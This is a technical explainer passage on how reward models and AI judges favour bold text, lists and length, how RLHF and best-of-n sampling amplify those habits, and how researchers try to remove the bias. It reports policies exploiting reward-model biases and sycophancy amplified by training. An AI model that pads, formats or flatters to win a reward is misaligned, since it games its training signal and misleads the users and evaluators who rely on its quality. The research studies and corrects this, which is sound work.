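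The human-preference standard is based on asking people what they prefer. A reward model stands in for human preference, and people read the layout along with the words. Numbered steps make it easier for a cook who looks away from a recipe to find the right step again, so a reward model that ignores the numbers misses something useful. The benchmark AlpacaEval started from a similar position. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), its developers randomised the order of the two responses but did not control for length or style, because they had found similar biases in people.

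The hard case is a wrong answer formatted in bullets. Readers who can't spot the error may choose the answer because it looks tidy, and a reward model that matched their choices perfectly would favour it too.

The correctness standard avoids this problem, and researchers can apply it without surveying people's tastes wherever they know the right answer. The best argument for it is that a wrong dose or date can do harm, while an unnecessary list is only a nuisance. *One Bias After Another* sets a stricter standard for length, which also rules out any effect of length among equally correct answers.

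In its weaker form, the correctness standard would allow a reward model to prefer headings in every condolence note. It is also harder to meet than it looks, because reward models often can't clearly separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model based on content alone would give the correct answer a 60% chance of being better, that answer leads by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 points, and a style bonus *b* of 0.5 for the other answer reverses the ranking. The smaller the lead, the smaller *b* has to be, so on difficult questions the standard comes close to requiring indifference to formatting.

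### What people prefer when the structure changes

The best evidence on how far reward models' preferences differ from people's comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For structure, length and jargon, the 100 queries were single-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers and rewrote them with more and then less of the feature being tested.

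Three paid participants in the United States and Britain judged each pair, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged. The four scalar reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork preference data. The three prompted judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models' 89.5% preference for structure would be a severe bias under the indifference standard. But people chose the structured version about as often, so the models' miscalibration was only about 15% for structure, against an average of 39.4% over all five features. The models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. By the human-preference standard, then, the models overvalued length and jargon, but their preference for structure was roughly right.

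The reward models are "roughly right" only about the overall rate. If people choose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, a rule that always picks it, without reading either version, disagrees with them on just 10.5%. A judge that picked it at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or 18.8%. The reward models disagree on 15%, which is between the two (the paper also gives a figure of 12.6%), and with 100 pairs, sampling error could account for most of these differences. The result is therefore no evidence that the models can tell which questions people want answered in prose. The queries were also a poor test of that, because one-sentence questions leave out most requests to write something, such as a condolence note.

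These figures also do not show whether the models give structure the right weight. The published agreement rate for structure, 80.7%, implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about 42% of the 95 pairs that had a clear majority. If that rate was similar whichever version won, about 74% of individual votes went to the structured version. A Bradley-Terry model that predicts one person's vote should then score the structured version about 1 point higher. A model that scored it 5 points higher would have the same skew and miscalibration as one that scored it 1 point higher, but would be far more likely to rank a structured wrong answer above a plain correct one.

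The training data contained a similar preference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the structured response won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one response was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed structure more in the rewritten pairs because little else differed. Majority voting probably also widened the gap between the rewritten pairs and the training data, since structured responses won an estimated 74% of individual votes but 89.5% of majority votes.

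Across all five features, the mean correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of human ones. The difference in sign matters more than the ratio, because it shows that on average people mildly disliked these features while the reward model favoured them. However, the average is a poor guide to formatting, because people liked structure, one of the five features.

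The paper's printed prompt for removing structure is a copy of its prompt for removing flattery. If the experiment used that prompt, some of the versions meant to be plain may have kept their structure. The strong preferences suggest that the structured and plain versions did differ, so the error is probably only in the appendix.

The same paper also shows that the standards can conflict. Extra training against structure reduced the reward models' preference for it but slightly increased their disagreement with people.

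### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has had to choose between these standards for a public ranking. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes between anonymous chatbots, with one strength *s* for each chatbot. In *Does style matter?*, the research group LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, added style to the same regression:

P(A beats B) = σ( s(A) − s(B) + k₁z₁ + k₂z₂ + k₃z₃ + k₄z₄ )

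The four *z* terms measure differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the regression estimates the *k* coefficients along with the strengths. Each difference is relative to the total:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives about −0.02 for an answer of 500 tokens against one of 520, but −0.33 for 20 tokens against 40, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised these values to make the coefficients comparable.

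Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If these are effects per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots, and one with a standard deviation more lists would win just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists was hard to distinguish from a preference for longer answers.

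The control had little effect at the very top of the ranking but a large effect just below it. The table shows some of the overall ranks, which include ties.

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
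| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four chatbots that had shared 6th place ended up ranked between 4th and 18th. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to joint 1st, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

Style control is still in use. Arena, the company that now runs the site, extended the method in 2025 to count emojis and classify tone. Arena found that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank with those controls, while Claude 3.7 rose. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default for ordinary chat. Arena now publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control. In May 2026 it added terms to the regression for two other biases,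 including a preference for the answer on the left. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar controls on a rival leaderboard for length, Markdown and loading time.

### Can style control remove real quality?

The main objection is that good answers are often longer and better organised because of what they contain. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it explains its reasoning step by step. The regression has no variable for the explanation, so it attributes the gain to length.

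Suppose half of the length coefficient of 0.249 comes from useful explanations. A chatbot whose answers are one unit longer because it explains more would lose 0.249 points of strength, of which about 0.12 was real quality. In an otherwise even contest, losing 0.12 points would lower its share of the vote by about 3 percentage points. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity could also remove real quality.

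A fixed coefficient also can't represent preferences that depend on the request. In Arena's analysis of tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Similarly, a single coefficient for lists will be too small for recipes and too large for condolence notes.

Defenders of style control reply, with good reason, that leaving it out isn't neutral either. In an uncontrolled ranking, a chatbot benefits from every vote that its length or layout wins, including votes won by padding, and developers can take advantage of this. After questions about the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, the site's operators explained that Meta had customised it "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The control also removes only the part of quality that varies with the features it counts. A chatbot that is right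 more often at the same length and with the same layout keeps its advantage, and readers who consider layout part of quality can still consult the uncontrolled ranking.

Neither side can settle the matter with ordinary votes, because nobody assigned the length or layout of the answers at random, which is why LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs are a small-scale substitute, and they give the objection some support. Longer answers tend to win on the Arena, but when GPT-4o lengthened answers under instructions to change nothing else, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. Arena voters may read less carefully than paid participants who have to justify their choices, but the contrast suggests that much of the length coefficient reflects what longer answers contain.

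## What happens to a language model trained on a biased reward?

A language model trained on a biased reward uses the favoured format more, and the increase can be much larger than the size of the bias would suggest. In an experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, training raised the share of a model's answers containing bold text from 0.4% to 27%, while its scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by less than 4 points.

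### From a small bonus to a large habit

Suppose that formatting adds a bonus b to a response's score and is unrelated to its content. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, as the first section explained. The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of a formatted response by e^(b/β). If p is the share of formatted responses before training and p′ the share afterwards:

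p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × e^(b/β)

With a reward bonus of 0.3 for formatting, the Bradley-Terry rule gives only a 57% preference for the formatted version of two equally good responses. But if the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, training on that reward multiplies the odds of a formatted response by e³, about 20, and raises the share of formatted responses from 5% to 51%.

The same formula applies to correct answers, and it shows why formatting is easier to increase than correctness. If a policy never solves a certain problem, p = 0 for correct answers to it, and no bonus for correctness can raise p. The same policy can put any answer in bold, so a bonus for bold text can make it do so more often.

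Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that doesn't assume a constant bonus. Training makes a feature more common if responses with it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than responses without it. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so when β is small, a few very high-scoring responses can determine whether the feature becomes more or less common.

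In experiments on sycophancy, reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user on 30% to 40% of prompts in which the user stated a false belief. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. If formatting behaves in the same way, optimising against a single reward model could add lists to some kinds of answer and remove them from others.

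### When the bonus picks the winner

In best-of-n sampling, the formatting bonus matters most when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have bold text, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.1 for bold.

Only bold answers with a quality above 0.9 can score more than 1, and they make up 2% of all answers. If the n candidates include at least one of these, a bold answer wins. Otherwise, a bold answer wins about 20% of the time, as it would without the bonus. For n of 4 or more, the chance that a bold answer wins is therefore very close to 1 − 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ. The last column shows the result if quality ranges from 0 to 10 and the bonus stays at 0.1.

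| Candidates (n) | Bold winner, quality from 0 to 1 | Bold winner, quality from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 16 | 42% | 23% |
| 64 | 78% | 30% |
| 256 | 99.5% | 52% |

Without the bonus, the figure would be 20% in every row, so at n = 256 in the middle column the bonus replaces a better plain answer about 80% of the time. Quality never falls by more than 0.1, so a policy's style can change almost completely while its answers get only slightly worse.

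The example caps quality, so the best candidates score close together. This is realistic for easy questions, where many answers are fully correct. If quality instead followed a bell-shaped distribution with the same standard deviation as in the middle column, only about 40% of winners at n = 256 would be bold.

Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-256 sampling with four of the reward models described in the section on training data. One was trained without injected pairs, one with 500 pairs favouring bold, one with 1,000 favouring lists, and one with both sets. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the candidate responses. The table shows the percentage of selected responses with each format, for two sets of prompts.

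| Injected pairs | Bold, AlpacaEval | Lists, AlpacaEval | Bold, UltraFeedback | Lists, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no selection (one response) | 53.6 | 67.5 | 38.7 | 53.3 |
| none | 60.5 | 69.9 | 42.3 | 55.5 |
| bold | 65.8 | 72.8 | 45.5 | 57.2 |
| lists | 59.4 | 71.7 | 42.9 | 60.1 |
| bold and lists | 59.1 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 61.9 |

All four reward models increased both formats, including the one with no injected pairs. Some of that increase may reflect quality, if the formatted candidates were also more complete. The injected pairs usually made the increase larger. On AlpacaEval, however, the reward model with both sets of pairs preferred bold in 83% of minimal pairs but selected it slightly less often than the model with none. A reward model's win rate on minimal pairs is therefore only a rough guide to what it will select.

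### Offline and online training

Unlike best-of-n sampling, which only selects among a language model's responses, training changes what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with offline DPO, in which the reward model labels one fixed set of responses. The reward model trained with added bold pairs produced a stronger bias towards bold, and the one trained with both sets of pairs increased the language model's use of both formats.

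In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score. To compare online and offline training, Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, a model with only supervised fine-tuning, which rarely used bold. They used 60,000 prompts and the reward model whose training data included both sets of injected pairs, and they kept the number of reward-model queries equal. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses from the latest policy in each round. They also trained a policy with PPO. The results below are percentages, and the formatting shares are for AlpacaEval prompts.

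| Policy | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

The two online methods, PPO and iterative DPO, produced far more bold text than offline DPO. Only iterative DPO clearly produced more lists, since the 2-point difference between PPO and offline DPO is within sampling error.

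After its first round, with 20,000 pairs, the iterative policy was already about as biased as the offline policy trained on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues infer that, beyond some point, more training pairs do not add bias. The first round was a small offline run, because its responses came from the starting model, so the iterative policy's extra bias must have come from the second and third rounds.

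One reason is that later rounds contain more pairs in which formatting can decide the label. If 0.4% of responses have bold and the two responses in a pair are independent, about 150 of 20,000 pairs differ in bold. At 4.2%, about 1,600 do, so each round gives the reward model more chances to favour bold and the policy more examples to learn from. In an offline dataset, the number of such pairs stays fixed because the starting model wrote all the responses.

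A second possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy at each round, which lets the policy drift further in total. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 12. If each of three rounds did the same, the share of bold would reach 86%, well above the 26.9% observed. Resetting the reference could therefore explain the whole difference between iterative and offline DPO. PPO also produced much more bold than offline DPO, even though it normally keeps one reference throughout, but its penalty may have differed in strength.

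This effect can occur without injected biased pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured a policy that Dong and colleagues had trained from the same starting model, using iterative DPO and a reward model built on ordinary preference data. It used bold in 41.5% of its answers. A PPO policy from another project, with the same starting model but a different reward model, used bold in 7.9% of its answers and lists in 57.4%. The reward model's preferences may matter as much as whether training is online.

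### One format for every prompt

A reward model can also learn to favour one kind of document over another. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this prompt-template bias. It arises because the Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt.

Suppose that in the reward model's training data, requests for technical articles are always answered with technical articles, and requests for advertisements with advertisements. The reward model can then add 5 points to every technical article without changing the loss, because both responses in each pair get the same bonus. During reinforcement learning, the policy may answer a request for an advertisement with a technical article. If the reward model still adds the bonus, the article can score higher than an advertisement would.

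In one example from Wang, Shi and colleagues, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary scalar reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. The gap of 0.14 amounts to only a 53% preference for the article, but the article should have lost clearly. In another example, the user wanted a journal entry about stargazing, and the same model ranked the technical article last of five formats, so the bias towards technical articles doesn't override every request.

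Their remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second linear head that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts C(x), the typical score for responses to that prompt. The loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + η × [ (r(x, chosen) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))² ]

The policy then trains on r(x, y) − C(x). Subtracting C(x) can't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, because it is the same for both. Any change in the ranking must come from the extra loss term, which keeps scores close to the level predicted from the prompt. In the healthy-eating example, the retrained model scored the advertisement higher, at −4.19 against −5.76.

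Used by itself, the template correction lowered accuracy on the chat part of RewardBench from 89.7% to 74.0%, and the trained policy's average score on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 3.09 to 2.98. A version that also corrects for length scored 88.2% on chat and 3.67 on MT-Bench, but that improvement can't be credited to the template correction alone.

Wang, Shi and colleagues state that policies end up writing in one format whatever the prompt requests. They base this on their experience with commercial products and the theory above. In their experiments, they measured reward scores and the policies' general performance, but did not count the formats the policies used. The claim is plausible, but it is unknown how often this happens or how severe it is.

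### Leaderboards with model judges

Format bias in a judge can also make a trained policy look better than it is. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of minimal pairs and the plain version in 1%, with ties in the rest. In the experiment above, the PPO policy had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than the offline DPO policy, although it was 6 points worse at mathematics. It also used bold five times as often. The win rate controls for length but not for bold, so formatting may explain part of the PPO policy's lead.

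Many high-ranking models on AlpacaEval used a lot of formatting. One version of Gemma 2 9B used bold in 96% of its answers and lists in 82%. To see how much formatting affects rankings, Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model and again with one trained to ignore bold and lists. In the second ranking, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 2nd to 5th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 3rd to 1st. All four Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 models fell, but both reward models were built on Llama, so a preference for Llama's style may remain in both rankings.

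Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language-model judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warned that style bias could disadvantage models whose training text contained less Markdown.

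Leaderboards partly correct for length and style. AlpacaEval's official ranking uses the length-controlled win rate (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026), and Arena-Hard's official configuration combines a Gemini 2.5 judge with style control (*Behind Aggregate Scores*, 2026). These controls don't stop a policy from learning other features that appeal to judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8B policy trained against a reasoning judge came second on both parts of Arena-Hard v2, even with style control.

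Human votes create a similar incentive. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, or about 54% of votes between equally strong models. With controls for length and language, the increase in odds was 11%, compared with 8% for length. Bold text mattered more here than in the Chatbot Arena regression, although the two studies scaled their measures differently.

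Adjusting for formatting moved one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th, and the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the adjusted rankings did not agree better with capability benchmarks, so a fall after adjustment doesn't prove that a model's original rank was too high.

### Evidence from released models

The most direct link between a reward and a deployed model's style involves word choice rather than Markdown. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score responses with those words higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

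The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. Mentions rose there by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the supervised training data of a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's responses, which then become training examples. Bold text and lists could spread in the same way, but OpenAI did not examine them.

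For formatting, the closest evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, an openly released model trained with ArmoRM as its reward model. Bold appeared in 90.9% of its AlpacaEval answers, compared with 86.9% for Gemma-2-9B-it, and exclamation marks appeared in 31.4%, compared with 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues point out that these differences match ArmoRM's biases towards bold and against exclamation marks. The comparison has no control, such as the same model trained the same way with a different reward model.

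The evidence that biased rewards cause heavy formatting is even weaker for most commercial chatbots. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used bold far more often than Llama-3-8B-SFT. Meta's reward models may have caused the difference, but the two models also learned from different supervised examples, which alone can teach a model to use bold. To separate the two causes, researchers would need Meta's reward scores for pairs of answers that differ only in formatting, and the share of formatted answers at each stage of training.

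## Can the bias be removed by changing the training?

Developers can remove most of a reward model's preference for a format by changing its training, if they know which format to target. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reduced the win rates for bold text and lists from about 90% to about 50% with little change in general accuracy. But some other attempts seem to have left the model biased against the targeted feature, and one weakened the preference for bold but strengthened the preference for lists.

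### Deleting formatted pairs

The simplest fix is to delete every preference pair in which either response contains the format. In the simple model from the section on training data, the weight on formatting then never changes, because no remaining pair differs in formatting.

Zhang and colleagues did this for bold and lists in their UltraFeedback pairs. The win rate fell from 89% to 49% for bold and from 92.5% to 52.5% for lists, both within sampling error of no bias. But so many answers contain lists that they had to delete 57% of the pairs, leaving about 31,000 of 71,600. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points in each of its four categories.

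They attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. That is plausible, but deleting the pairs with lists also removes questions that invite lists. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs instead would show how much of the loss comes from size alone.

### One head for quality and one for the format

*ODIN* (2024) keeps all the data and adds a second linear head to the reward model. Training pushes one head to correlate with response length and the other not to. Developers then discard the length head and use the other one to train the policy. According to the paper, this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length.

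Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting. Write q for the score from the quality head and f for the score from the format head. The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ( (q + f of chosen) − (q + f of rejected) )

A second loss separates the two heads:

correlation loss = |ρ(q, count)| − ρ(f, count)

Here *count* is the number of bold words or list items in a response, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. The correlation loss is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with the count and the format score is perfectly correlated with it. Training minimises the ranking loss plus λ times the correlation loss, with λ set to 0.1 or 0.2.

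If formatted responses win 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the ranking loss is lowest when the formatted response scores log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than the other. The format head can produce all of that difference, so discarding the head removes the preference.

Like ArmoRM's verbosity correction, the method can also penalise real quality if formatted responses in the data tend to have better content.

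#### Why rare formats need reordering

Bold is rare in preference data. If 2% of responses contain it, a random group of 16 responses has a 72% chance of containing none. Every bold count in that group is then zero, so the correlation between bold and score is undefined. If only one response has bold, the correlation depends heavily on that response's score.

Zhang and colleagues therefore reordered the data to group pairs with the format together, and skipped the correlation loss wherever every count was zero. They also removed test pairs in which only one response was formatted, so that the bias would not raise measured accuracy. The table shows win rates and RewardBench accuracy (%).

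| Training | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads for bold, no reordering | 56.0 | not reported | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads for bold, reordered | 54.5 | not reported | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
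| Two heads for bold and lists, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Without reordering, the correction for bold lowered chat accuracy by 14 points. With reordering, the model lost almost no accuracy in chat or safety and improved in reasoning. The final win rates, 50.5% and 53%, also show no sign of overcorrection.

These results must have come from the quality head, which *ODIN* also uses for evaluation, although the paper says that only the format head was used. The format head is trained to correlate with bold and lists, so its score should favour formatted responses almost every time, which is incompatible with win rates near 50%. That statement in the paper probably has the wrong symbol.

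Two-head training adds just one linear head and needs no new data. But it only works for features that a program can count, and developers have to choose those features in advance.

### Adding pairs in which the format loses

Developers can also add training pairs that contradict the bias, but the simple model shows how easily they can overcorrect. Suppose 1,000 training pairs differ only in formatting, and the formatted response wins 600 of them. The weight on formatting, b, settles at log(600 / 400), or 0.41. The table shows b after developers add more pairs.

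| Pairs added | b |
|---|---|
| none | 0.41 |
| 200 in which the plain response wins | 0 |
| 500 in which the plain response wins | −0.41 |
| 500 ties | 0.27 |
| 2,000 ties | 0.13 |

A pair labelled as a tie counts as half a win for each response, so the training loss on that pair is lowest when the reward model scores both responses equally. Adding ties between formatted and unformatted responses shrinks the bias without ever reversing it. Developers can get the same reduction with far fewer pairs by adding ones in which the formatted response loses, but if they add too many, the model starts to favour unformatted responses.

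#### Counterfactual augmentation

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned existing reward models on pairs in which only the rejected response had one of their five features. To make these, they took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to include it, and left the chosen response unchanged. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

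Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Average accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and for structure it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, so training on pairs in which the structured answer always lost moved them away from human preferences. With 100 test pairs, chance could account for some of the rise. The same change would count as an improvement under the indifference standard.

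#### Other ways to build the pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both pairs with a winner and ties. To make the pairs with a winner, a language model rewrites answers to improve or damage qualities that should matter, such as accuracy. The ties are pairs that differ mainly in features that shouldn't matter. According to a summary by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that adding ties makes preference training less vulnerable to irrelevant features without harming what it learns about relevant ones.

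*RRM* (2024) builds extra training pairs from responses to other prompts, so no response has to be rewritten. For a question about bread, for example, the reward model has to prefer a plain answer about bread to a well-formatted answer about tax law. Across many such pairs, the off-topic response is formatted about as often as the relevant one, which weakens the link between formatting and being preferred. The pairs also compare different kinds of document, which ordinary preference data does not, so they might reduce prompt-template bias. However, the pairs are easy, and once the model recognises off-topic answers, the score gap is large and the gradient is close to zero, so the model learns little more about formatting from them.

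*DynaCF* (2026) replaces the language-model rewriter with rules that substitute or normalise surface features. It discards versions that differ too much from the original and requires versions of mathematics and code answers to keep their numbers. These rules avoid much of the accidental change in content that complicated the tests described earlier. However, turning a list into good prose by rule is harder than deleting asterisks.

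### A causal method for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built a much larger set of rewritten pairs. They worked only on length, but the same steps could apply to formatting:

1. They sampled 50,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection in which the preferred response was clearly longer.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 versions with the same content but a different length, and 471,000 with different content but about the same length. A classifier checked whether the content had really stayed the same or changed.
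3. A reference reward model compared the responses again after each change of length. If more than half of these changes reversed its preference, the pair counted as length-biased. This was true of 47% of the pairs.
4. For each biased pair, they added comparisons in which the longer response, cut to the length of the other, now lost. They also added comparisons between a response and a worse version of the same length. This produced 412,286 training pairs.

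The third step relies heavily on the reference model, because its comparison at matched length replaces the original label, even though the labeller preferred the longer answer. If the shortened version lost something the labeller valued, the new label is wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned a 3B reward model on these pairs and then trained a policy against it with PPO. For comparison, they built their own version of *ODIN* on the same base model. In the table, "Short preferred" is accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people chose the much shorter response. The last two columns describe the policies, which were compared with Llama-2-7B-chat.

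| Reward model | Short preferred (%) | RewardBench (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 48.6 | 19.0 | 2,048 |
| Two heads | 46.3 | 49.6 | 12.2 | 1,026 |
| Causal method | 49.3 | 50.6 | 37.2 | 1,118 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without harming general performance. The reward model's own scores only weakly support this, because a model that scored responses at random would also get about 50% in the first two columns. After retraining, the model's accuracy was close to 50% in all four RewardBench categories, and its chat accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%.

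The policy results are more convincing. PPO with the new reward raised the policy's win rate from 17.0% to 37.2%, which random rewards would be unlikely to do. But it also roughly halved the length of the policy's answers. A reward model with no length bias could have this effect if the earlier answers were badly padded, but the retrained reward model may instead favour short answers.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning a small set of added weights while leaving the reward head frozen. Accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter stayed at 24.8%, so this lighter training did not reduce the length bias.

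### OffsetBias: less bold, more lists

OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained with rejected responses that its developers wrote to look good despite containing serious errors. After the retraining, the preference for bold was weaker, but the win rate for lists had risen by 15.5 points, which is too much to be sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues note that the developers had not explicitly considered formatting. This explains why a bias could survive, but not why it grew. The data did not simply favour lists either, since the rejected response in one published pair is a numbered list with bold headings.

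One possible explanation is that features overlap inside the network. In an invented example, turning prose into a list adds 0.5 to a "looks complete" feature and subtracts 0.5 from a "wordy" feature. If the reward head gives these features weights of 1 and 0.8, the list gains 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points. If retraining on long, bad answers then changes the weight on wordiness to −0.4, the list gains 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 points, although nobody trained the model to score lists higher.

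A benchmark that combines several features can miss this kind of exchange. OffsetBias scores 83.9% on Easy and 56.9% on Hard in RM-Bench figures that Wang, Donoway and Murfet reproduce. This 27-point gap is smaller than that of most scalar models of its size in the earlier tables. Developers who correct one feature therefore need to test the others separately.

### Bias-aware training for critics and scalar models

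Zhou and colleagues targeted all twelve biases in JudgeBiasBench at once. For biases in how a response is written, including formatting, they had GPT-4o write extra rejected responses that contain a subtle error and strongly display the biased feature. They then had GPT-4o check that the chosen response was still better, and removed the 11.9% of examples that failed. Two human annotators reviewed 100 of the remaining examples and judged that 87 displayed the intended feature and that the chosen response was better in 96.

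The critic first learned from 100 worked examples of reasoning for each bias. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote four judgments of each pair. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, and badly structured output lost 0.5. The algorithm made judgments with above-average rewards more likely.

**Scalar models.** The scalar model compared the chosen response with all the rejected ones together, using a contrastive loss:

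loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen response, s⁻ is the score of the original rejected response, and the sᵢ are the scores of the biased responses. The constant τ was 0.5. With no biased responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score gap divided by τ.

The loss pushes down hardest on the rejected response with the highest score. Suppose the chosen response scores 2, the original rejected one 1 and a biased one 1.8. The exponentials of twice these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 36.6. The loss pushes each rejected response down in proportion to its exponential, so it pushes the biased one down about five times as hard as the original rejected one.

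The table compares this training with ordinary preference data and with OffsetBias data. The bias sensitivity rates cover all the biases that apply to each design, not just formatting.

| Judge | Training data | Bias sensitivity rate (%) | Accuracy before injection (%) | Accuracy after injection (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
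| Critic, Qwen2.5-7B | OffsetBias | 20.5 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| Critic, Qwen2.5-7B | bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 69.8 |
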